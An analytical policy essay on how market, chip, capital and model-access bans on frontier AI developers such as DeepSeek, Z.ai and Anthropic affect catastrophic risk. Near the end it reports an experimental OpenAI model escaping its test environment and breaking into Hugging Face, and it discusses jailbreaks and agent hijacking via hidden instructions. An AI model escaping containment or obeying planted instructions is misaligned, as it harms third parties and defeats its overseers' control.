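# Does shutting a frontier AI developer out of markets change the risk of catastrophe from its systems?

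## What exclusion from markets means and how it could change the risk

In AI policy, exclusion means any measure that keeps an AI developer from selling in a market or from buying what it needs there, such as chips, rented computing power, capital or other companies' models. Many governments adopted such measures in early 2025, after the Chinese startup DeepSeek announced a low-cost model to rival ChatGPT. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use that February, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a country-by-country list from Reuters. The United States has since tightened the supply of chips to Chinese developers, and in 2026 it also acted against an American developer, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

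Officials mostly defend these measures as protection for data, trade secrets or national security. Those goals are different from reducing the risk of a catastrophe from the developer's systems, and a ban can keep government data safe while increasing that risk.

### Developers, their models and the two routes to catastrophe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day, or close to it. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the most common Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. People commonly put the Chinese companies some months behind the American ones, though *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the evidence for that lag as shaky.

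Training a model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means they hold the weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API). DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The difference matters a great deal for exclusion because the developer of a closed model can shut it off for everyone. Anthropic received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By that night it was disabling two models for every customer, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. DeepSeek could not fully comply with a similar order, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

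Distillation is the training of a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described a case in 2025 in which DeepSeek used its flagship model to teach Meta's Llama, and the student then beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on certain benchmarks. Because of distillation, access to a rival's model counts as an input, much as chips do. In September 2026 three American security agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale and named six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*.

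Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and they add outside measures such as filters on inputs and outputs, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past these safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous help, from narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the successful ones by monitoring, for which it keeps customer data for 30 days. A developer can't monitor an open-weight model this way when it runs on someone else's computer, and that person can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

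Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass harm, which could come about mainly through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person, group or state uses a system to do the harm, for example to develop a pathogen or attack a power grid. Misuse on a much smaller scale has already happened. According to Anthropic, whose account RUSI relays, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This could happen without any customers, since it could begin on the developer's own servers before a product goes on sale. A sales ban can directly limit some misuse by keeping a model from some of its users, but it can affect loss of control only indirectly, through the developer's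 money, pace and habits.

### The kinds of exclusion

Bans vary widely in how much they restrict. The narrowest is a procurement ban, in which a government refuses to buy or use a product itself. In an order it made public in October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Private firms and individuals in the United States can still use them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

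A general sales ban, which stops a developer from selling to any buyer in a market, is rarer. Italy blocked the DeepSeek app in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads the next month but restored the service by the end of April, according to Newsmax. The broadest American proposal, a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would have outlawed all Chinese-developed AI. The Cato Institute saw no clear momentum behind the bill at the time, and the DHS order is much narrower.

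Other measures restrict what the developer can buy. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Commerce Department can also put a named company on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell to that company, which officials refuse by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but by June 2026 the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

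Denial of model access cuts a developer off from other companies' models, which it might want to code with, study or distill. The nearest recent example was a side effect of the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the directive covered access to the two models by all foreign nationals. It therefore also covered the engineers of every foreign competitor.

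Bars on capital keep investors or buyers away from a developer. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, an AI firm, and the venture capital fund that had backed it. China has also used such a bar, forcing Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI agent startup with Chinese roots. Some lists that sound like bars on capital have less legal force. The statute for the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies only requires the list to be published, DLA Piper (2026) explains, and the Treasury's sanctions came from a different law. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, still challenged its place on the Pentagon's list in court.

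Lastly, a home government can stop its own developer from selling abroad. In October 2026 China proposed restricting the export of weights and source code for models that meet certain thresholds, one of which is 2 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft has wide gaps, since foreign customers could still use the restricted models through apps and websites, and open-source releases would get quick, in some cases automatic, licences. Within about a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration and could deploy abroad, according to a Chinese state-media affiliate cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*. The American directive to Anthropic, which has since ended, was a far blunter restriction of the same kind.

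### Exclusion compared with what?

Any claim about the effect of exclusion needs a stated alternative for comparison. One alternative is unconditional engagement, in which the developer buys and sells freely with no safety requirements attached. Another is conditional access, in which the market is open to the developer only if it meets stated safety requirements.

Conditional access already exists, at least in modest forms. Italy's competition authority closed a case against DeepSeek in December 2025 after the company committed, among other things, to provide warnings in Italian that its output may be inaccurate and to work on reducing false answers. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists the commitments. They concern consumer information and have little to do with catastrophe, but they show a Chinese developer accepting terms from a foreign regulator.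 The end of the Fable and Mythos affair is closer to the subject. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June 2026 after Anthropic agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards and more cooperation with the government, MeriTalk reported.

Whether exclusion seems to raise or lower the risk usually depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a large market shuts out a developer with poor safeguards. Compared with unconditional engagement, the ban reduces the developer's revenue and sacrifices no safety improvements, because unconditional engagement doesn't require any. Compared with conditional access, the same ban gives up leverage, because the developer might have improved its safeguards to get in and now has no commercial reason to do so. A writer can therefore make exclusion look good by choosing the first comparison, or bad by choosing the second, without saying anything false.

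Conditional access is also easy to idealise. In practice it amounts to unconditional engagement if nobody can check whether the developer keeps its promises, and to exclusion if the terms are so heavy that no developer would accept them. It makes sense to compare exclusion with what the government in question would actually do instead, which may be neither conditional access nor unconditional engagement. The US government's reason for holding back from listing DeepSeek in June 2026, for example, was diplomatic and unrelated to the company's safety practice.

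Some groups support one kind of exclusion and oppose another. The Cato Institute, for example, opposed a catch-all ban on Chinese AI but supported keeping DeepSeek off federal systems.

### Five effects to add up

Exclusion can change the risk in five ways:

- (a) How fast the developer advances. Sales, chips, capital and access to other models all feed its research, and losing them may slow it down, or may push it to find substitutes.
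- (b) How careful it is. A developer may adopt safeguards to win or keep customers, and it may cut corners if it is short of money or computing power.
- (c) Who gets its systems. A ban takes some users away and may send the developer looking for others, or lead it to give its weights away.
- (d) What outsiders know and can do in time. Customers, researchers and officials learn about a system by using it and by talking to the people who built it, and a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.
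- (e) How rivals behave. They may relax when a competitor drops out, or they may hurry because they expect it to come back with chips and models of its own.

The net effect is the sum (a) + (b) + (c) + (d) + (e), where each term is measured against the same alternative and a positive number means more risk. Separating the terms makes it harder to mistake an argument about one of them for an argument about the total, though it doesn't provide values for any of them. For example, someone who shows that a chip ban slows a developer down has established something about (a), but the other four terms remain open.

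Some terms can raise the risk while others lower it, and sometimes a single term does both. RUSI argues that when Washington cuts foreigners off from American models, other countries have more reason to rely on open-weight ones. For (c), fewer people would then have access to a very capable closed model, but more would use models that no developer monitors. On (d), the Cato Institute argues that a ban on Chinese models would leave American security researchers without the hands-on knowledge they need to defend against those models.

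The Cato Institute credits competition from DeepSeek with pushing Google to build a far more efficient model, Gemma 3, and it counts the loss of such pressure as a harm to innovation. But the same loss might reduce the risk of catastrophe, under (e), if companies that feel less hurried spend more time testing.

Adding the terms together is a simplification, because they affect one another. Careful safeguards, under (b), reduce risk much less if the developer publishes its weights and users can strip the safeguards out. Slower progress, under (a), reduces risk more if outsiders use the extra months to prepare. Term (e) goes slightly beyond the question, since it covers harm from rivals' systems rather than the excluded developer's. It still belongs in the sum, because a ban that made DeepSeek safer could increase the overall risk if it made everyone else more reckless.

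### What governments say the bans are for

Few of these measures have the stated purpose of reducing catastrophic risk. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS cited the company's collection of user data and its storage in China, the transfer of prompts and responses to servers there, and security flaws found by forensic analysts. The last reason DHS listed was that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons.

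DeepSeek could resolve most of DHS's complaint by fixing its app, moving its servers to Virginia and somehow putting itself beyond the reach of Chinese law. Its model would still be just as useful to someone planning a biological attack.

The other American measures have different grounds, with a similar gap. The Commerce Department added the Singapore firm Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary to the Entity List in November 2026 because of a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users, as quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary ever did so. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan over stolen trade secrets. The November chip rule comes closer because it is meant to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump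 Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). That bears directly on (a), but the rule's official purpose is to protect US national security and foreign policy interests, and officials can write a rule for that purpose without considering whether a slower Chinese developer is also a more careful one.

There are exceptions. When OpenAI urged Washington in 2025 to restrict DeepSeek, it argued, among other things, that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. That is a misuse argument, though it came from a direct competitor, and TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* noted that there was no direct evidence of state control. Among governments, the clearest exceptions are states restraining their own companies. China's Commerce Ministry defended its draft export controls by citing attacks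 on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, which covers both routes to catastrophe. The American directive to Anthropic apparently arose from a jailbreak, so it too concerned misuse. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times reads the Chinese draft as a signal to the West about industries where China has an edge. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Beijing calls the security case against DeepSeek a pretext.

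The effects of a ban do not depend on its motive. An order meant to protect personal data still takes customers away from the developer, and it may still change how the developer treats outsiders. But when a measure affects catastrophic risk only as a side effect, the officials who wrote it had no particular reason to check whether it raises or lowers that risk, or to let the developer regain access by improving its safety practices. DHS must review the DeepSeek order within a year and annually after that, but on the grounds DHS has given, stronger safeguards against biological misuse would count for very little.

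## Whether lost sales, chips and model access slow the developer

An AI developer spends money on chips and uses them to train models. A sales ban reduces the money it has to spend, while a ban on inputs can stop it from buying what it needs most, even if it has just as much money. Either could slow the developer, which is effect (a), but by very different amounts.

The effect of lost sales depends mainly on how much of the developer's computing power its sales pay for. Suppose sales cover a fifth of the computing budget, investors cover the rest, and a ban takes away a quarter of the sales. The developer then loses 5% of its computing power (0.2 × 0.25) if the investors don't react. The DHS order on DeepSeek probably reduces the company's computing power by much less than that, since civilian agencies are a small part of the market and DeepSeek gives its weights away anyway.

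Investors might react, though, because they are paying for sales they expect in later years. A ban that closes a large future market could drive them away before it has much effect on current revenue. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models in general since July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that developers at a leading Chinese lab are worried about this.

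### Turning lost computing power into months

There is a simple way to estimate the delay from lost computing power. Say that a developer's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and that a ban takes away a fraction f of it. The developer has 1 − f of its old computing power left, and after d years of growth it has (1 − f) × g^d. It is back at its old level when that expression equals 1, which gives

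d = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(g).

From then on it reaches every later level d years late as well. The table gives the result in months for two growth rates.

| Share of computing power lost | Delay if computing power grows 5× a year | Delay if it grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 25% | 2.1 months | 5.0 months |
| One third | 3.0 months | 7.0 months |
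| 50% | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 10.3 months | 24 months |

These delays are short, at least in the middle column. Losing three quarters of its chips delays a developer that grows fivefold a year by less than a year. The 5% loss from the sales ban above delays it by about twelve days.

The formula assumes a single loss followed by growth at the old rate, so it understates the effect of a ban that also slows later growth. If growth falls from fivefold to threefold a year, the developer needs about 17.6 months to grow as much as it used to in 12, and it falls further behind every year.

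It also measures a delay in computing power. That equals the delay in capability only if capability tracks computing power, and several things can break the link:

- Efficiency gains. Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model on fewer chips, and a developer short of chips has more reason to look for them. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is the company's own claim.
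- Distillation. A rival's answers can stand in for some of the developer's own computing power.
- Subsidy. A government or a rich parent company can pay for replacement chips, so that the real f is smaller than the ban suggests.

All three make the true delay shorter than the formula's estimate. But the estimate can also be too low, because a large training run needs many chips working together, and a developer that loses its one big cluster can't replace it with small ones. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Chinese companies are looking for ways to reach data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China, and industry insiders expect trouble finding clusters big enough to train new models.

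### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States began controlling exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it barred exporters from sending such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't expressly say whether renting counted, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. So Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Chinese customers in South-East Asia were signing contracts for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

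The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), responded with the chip rule, which it filed on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls.

The rule measures computing power in units of total processing performance, a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do. The licence requirement applies above 12 million units if the seller knows how the data centre will use its chips. It covers customers with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries. The Business Times puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 16,000 units per chip. Tencent's Japanese contract covers twenty times as many chips, and they are newer than the H100.

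BIS tried to close the obvious ways around the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer across connected sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A provider that already owns its chips still needs a licence to switch them to Chinese customers above the threshold, because the change of use counts as a new transfer. If a data centre won't say enough about how it screens its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out a gap: it is unclear under the rule whether a provider must add its separate Chinese customers together.

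The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Certain companies headquartered in America are exempt. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times.

A data centre that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop the service, or it faces future export restrictions. Applying for a licence by that date isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant" here. The threat of future restrictions alone might not deter a provider that already has all the chips it wants. But BIS claims that its 2023 rule had already made such rentals illegal. The National Law Review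 mocks this claim and Morrison Foerster calls it contestable, but a provider that takes it seriously also has to worry about liability for past rentals.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh, who again relies on Nikkei Asia. If the rule removed all rented access and computing power otherwise grew fivefold a year, the formula gives a delay of about two months if the share is a quarter and three months if it is a third. These figures are rough, and even China's total capacity is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

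The effect on individual developers can also differ widely from the national average. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). An estimate of two months might therefore be about right for the country but far too low for Moonshot.

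The rule may also prove weaker than a ban. BIS says it will review existing providers' requests case by case, VOA reports. Washington also still allows some direct sales. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company can get a licence to ship some chips to China if the total is no more than half of what American customers receive of the same product. But in August the market research firm TrendForce (2026) considered shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China highly uncertain.

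### Denied access to rivals' models

Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and uses enormous amounts of computing power. Post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks, and developers can use a stronger model's answers as training material, which is called distillation. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocks on distillation will hurt some Chinese developers sooner than limits on rented chips will, because they will slow updates to existing models. He expects the chip limits to have a major impact on the pretraining of flagship models.

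Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to detect and block distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. By September Anthropic had attributed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

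Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and credits original changes to the model's architecture. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, so their figures warrant some caution. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the answers improved anyone's model.

People close to the Chinese companies gave better evidence that access to these models matters. They spoke anonymously to Reuters in late November, in the report that The Business Times carried. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't. One person said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become much harder to use. If that is true, it is somewhat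 at odds with Moonshot's public position, although the denial was specifically about K3. It also suggests that a block by two American companies makes distillation harder without ending it.

The same report gives the clearest forecast of what the chip rule might do. Moonshot usually goes about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. In the formula, with fivefold annual growth, a single six-month delay corresponds to losing about 55% of the company's computing power. If every later gap also doubles, and each release needs the same proportional increase in computing power, growth would drop from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year. That slowdown would be far more serious than the two-month delay for China as a whole.

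Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so it may make up some of the loss. One of the people familiar with Z.ai said the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule can't explain much of the delay up to late November, because it had been in force for only a week and existing providers had until February to get their licences. All these figures are also forecasts from people with a stake in the subject, and a company with shareholders and a late product has a reason to blame American controls.

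Comments from people in the industry fit these accounts. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of chip rules and distillation blocks a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, said in the same article that the restrictions had barely affected firms building applications on existing models. A developer can fall far behind on its next model without any drop in the use of its current one.

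### What the measured lag can and can't tell

If controls slow Chinese developers, the effect might show in how far they trail the leaders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months.

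The two figures differ mostly because they measure different things. CAISI's is for one Chinese model at one time. Epoch's is for open-weight models from any country as a group, and a group that always includes the current best model will look better than a single member. The figures also come from different tests.

How far a model appears to lag the leaders depends heavily on the tests used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, released in June 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. An index that relies heavily on tests of the first kind will show a short lag, because the leaders have little room left to improve and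 developers may have trained on public questions, knowingly or not. CAISI's estimate of the lag also varies with the capability measured. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, but similar in cyber capability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

CAISI's and Epoch's figures both measure how far a developer trails its rivals. Neither isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how the developer would have done without them. Differences in funding also contribute to the gap. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan said that a lack of chips holds back Chinese labs, especially startups, and he attributed the shortage to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure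 in 2025.

Distillation makes the lag even harder to interpret. A developer that distills a leader's model will trail the leader by roughly the time it takes to collect the outputs and train on them, and that time might stay the same even as the developer's chip supply gets much worse. The lag could then remain at six or eight months for years and suddenly lengthen once the leaders cut off access. Models released in 2027 will be a better test than any so far, because the distillation blocks and the chip rule will both have had time to take effect.

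### Z.ai since its blacklisting

The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Z.ai is therefore a natural case for checking whether that kind of exclusion can cripple a developer by itself.

The company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so its sales growth did not slow in its first year on the list. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong at a market value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion. CAISI thought the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

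A company's market value determines how much cash it can raise by selling shares. At Z.ai's value of $65 billion, new shares worth 1% of the company would bring in about $650 million, or six times its 2025 revenue, and it has announced plans to raise more capital through a second listing in Shanghai. Even if a foreign sales ban took away as much revenue as Z.ai earned in all of 2025, a small share issue would replace it as long as investors stayed willing to buy, so lost sales barely matter in the short term for a company in this position.

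Chips are harder to replace. Triolo told VOA that Z.ai has been working with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, on systems that use Huawei's Ascend processors. But Z.ai apparently still needed foreign computing power nearly two years after its blacklisting, since otherwise the November rule could hardly threaten to delay GLM-5.5. Most likely, the Entity List made it hard to buy American chips but left open, or seemed to leave open, the option of renting them.

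Z.ai might have grown faster without the listing, and it had a way around it, so its growth doesn't show that chip controls are useless. But it is evidence that blacklisting one company isn't enough to stop it, at least when investors are generous and other people's data centres are available. In November 2026 Z.ai was worth many times what it had been at the start of the year, based on figures to July, but its flagship model was late. It had plenty of money but seems to have been short of chips and of answers from its rivals' models.

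### Arguments for denial, and replies

Supporters of denial can point out that dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, tend to come with general capability, which takes computing power, so a developer with fewer chips reaches them later. Defenders can use the extra time to fix software, improve screening for biological threats or study closed models with the same abilities. The argument is strongest for developers that have weak safeguards and publish their weights. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits.

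The formula gives a sense of the scale. Open-weight cyber capability at the level of Opus 4.6 appeared about four months after Opus 4.6 itself. A further delay of two months, the estimate for China as a whole, would give defenders six months, which is half as long again. That seems worth having. But it requires the delay to apply to every developer that might publish a comparable model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about a month after GLM-5.2, so holding up Z.ai alone would have bought the world a few weeks at most. The November rule does better on this score than an Entity List entry, because it covers all Chinese companies at once. (Whether American developers would use a longer lead to be more careful belongs under (e).)

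The most common reply is that China will make its own chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend processors, according to Hindustan Times. TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, but that figure makes China look more self-sufficient than it is. It presumably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, and the top labs have kept using Nvidia hardware to build their flagship models, especially for the early stages of training.

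Huawei also struggles to make enough chips. It planned to make around 750,000 of its latest ones in 2026, far fewer than customers want, and American controls on chipmaking equipment make it hard to produce more. One of China's largest data centres, a Huawei facility in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers.

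Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. If he is right, restrictions delay China now but use up American leverage, and whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The case for restrictions is stronger if those capabilities arrive within two or three years than if they arrive in the late 2030s, when China may have good chips and the United States may have nothing left to withhold.

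There is no trade-off if China would have built its own chips anyway. Mike Kuiken, the vice chair of a congressional commission on China, argues that Beijing decided long ago not to depend on democratic countries' technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view and wants China to stay reliant on American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia. The evidence leans somewhat towards Kuiken. TrendForce reports that the Chinese government actively promoted domestic chips in 2026 even as it was reportedly considering easier imports of the H200. But outside pressure can still speed up an existing policy. Rui Ma, who runs a research firm on Chinese technology, thinks it could push companies to take domestic chips more seriously, and that progress will take a while in any case.

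Another objection is that a developer that can't rent chips abroad will depend more on Huawei, whose chips are scarce, and on the Chinese government, which can influence who gets them. The government could ask for military applications in return. It might instead ask for tighter control over dangerous models, since China's Commerce Ministry cited human control of AI when it proposed its own export restrictions. It is hard to say which is more likely, but it seems clear that foreign governments and customers would have less influence over a developer that no longer needs anything from them.

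### Does a squeezed developer cut safety first?

Critics of exclusion also worry about effect (b). Safety work brings in no revenue and delays releases, so it looks easy to cut when a developer has to cut something. A direct test would compare a company's safety spending before and after a ban. No such figures seem to be public for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, so the evidence is only indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from what the companies cut when chips ran short. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents that its chatbot would read, because it was moving computing power to training, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting usage. DeepSeek's choice is mildly worrying, since a company that puts its next model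 ahead of its users may well put it ahead of testing too. But this is evidence about service rather than testing, and Moonshot's limits may have had more to do with a surge of new customers than with any American rule.

A rough comparison of Z.ai and DeepSeek doesn't suggest that blacklisting makes developers careless. By June 2026, Z.ai had been on the Entity List for about 17 months, while DeepSeek had stayed off it. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, and seemed more resistant to jailbreaks, although it still answered far more of the biological questions than the American models did. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and GLM-5.2 was newer than DeepSeek's model. Z.ai also wasn't short of money, so its record is weak evidence of how a developer that is would behave.

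That last point might matter when choosing between kinds of exclusion. A chip ban leaves a well-funded developer with money that it can't spend on Nvidia hardware. Some of that money could go to safety researchers, whose work mostly needs far less computing power than pretraining does. A sales ban cuts the developer's revenue, and a developer without Z.ai's investors would have to reduce spending, quite possibly on staff whose work doesn't help to ship the next model. If either ban reduces safety work, it is more likely to be the sales ban, which also does the least to slow the developer.

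## Which dangers a sales ban reaches and which it leaves

A sales ban that barely slows a developer might still reduce the risk by keeping its systems away from people who would misuse them, or out of places where a failure would be disastrous. The size of this effect, effect (c), depends on which of four main routes would lead to the harm.

A customer could misuse the hosted service, in which the model runs on the developer's own servers. A ban cuts off customers in one country, but determined people often get around such barriers. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) relay federal findings that Chinese developers reached American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A criminal in the country that imposed the ban could use the same methods to reach the banned service. Attackers in other countries wouldn't need to, since the ban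 doesn't apply to them.

Someone could also misuse downloaded weights. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the two committees, the attacker used a Chinese-made tool for probing network defences, which ran on a DeepSeek model. The Korea Times notes that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025. They were worried about data leaks, and their ban could not have stopped an attacker with a copy of the weights.

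An agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code or changing files, could do damage inside a customer's systems, either by mistake or because an outsider hijacked it by hiding instructions in a document it reads. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, tested several DeepSeek models for hijacking. Agents running on the most secure of them were 12 times more likely than the American reference models to follow malicious instructions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). A ban works best against this danger, because an agent can't do this damage in systems where it isn't installed. But if the customer replaces it with an agent that is no safer, the risk remains.

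Lastly, a model could do damage while the developer is still training or testing it. A sales ban affects this risk only by reducing the developer's income.

| Route to harm | Ban on government purchases | Ban on all sales in one country |
|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses the hosted service | Hardly at all | Partly, but not for customers abroad |
| Someone misuses downloaded weights | No | Hardly at all |
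| An agent does damage in a customer's systems | Yes, within government | Yes, where customers comply |
| A model does damage in training or testing | No | Only through lost revenue |

AI systems have already caused harm during testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. According to preliminary accounts relayed by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, an experimental OpenAI model had escaped the environment meant to contain it. Hugging Face was a bystander, so refusing to buy from OpenAI would not have made it safer.

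Banning DeepSeek's products would not protect a country from an agent that escaped during a test in Hangzhou. The agent could attack an American hospital even if no American had ever used DeepSeek. Banning chip sales to the developer does more to reduce this danger than banning its products, because a developer with fewer chips has less capable models to lose control of.

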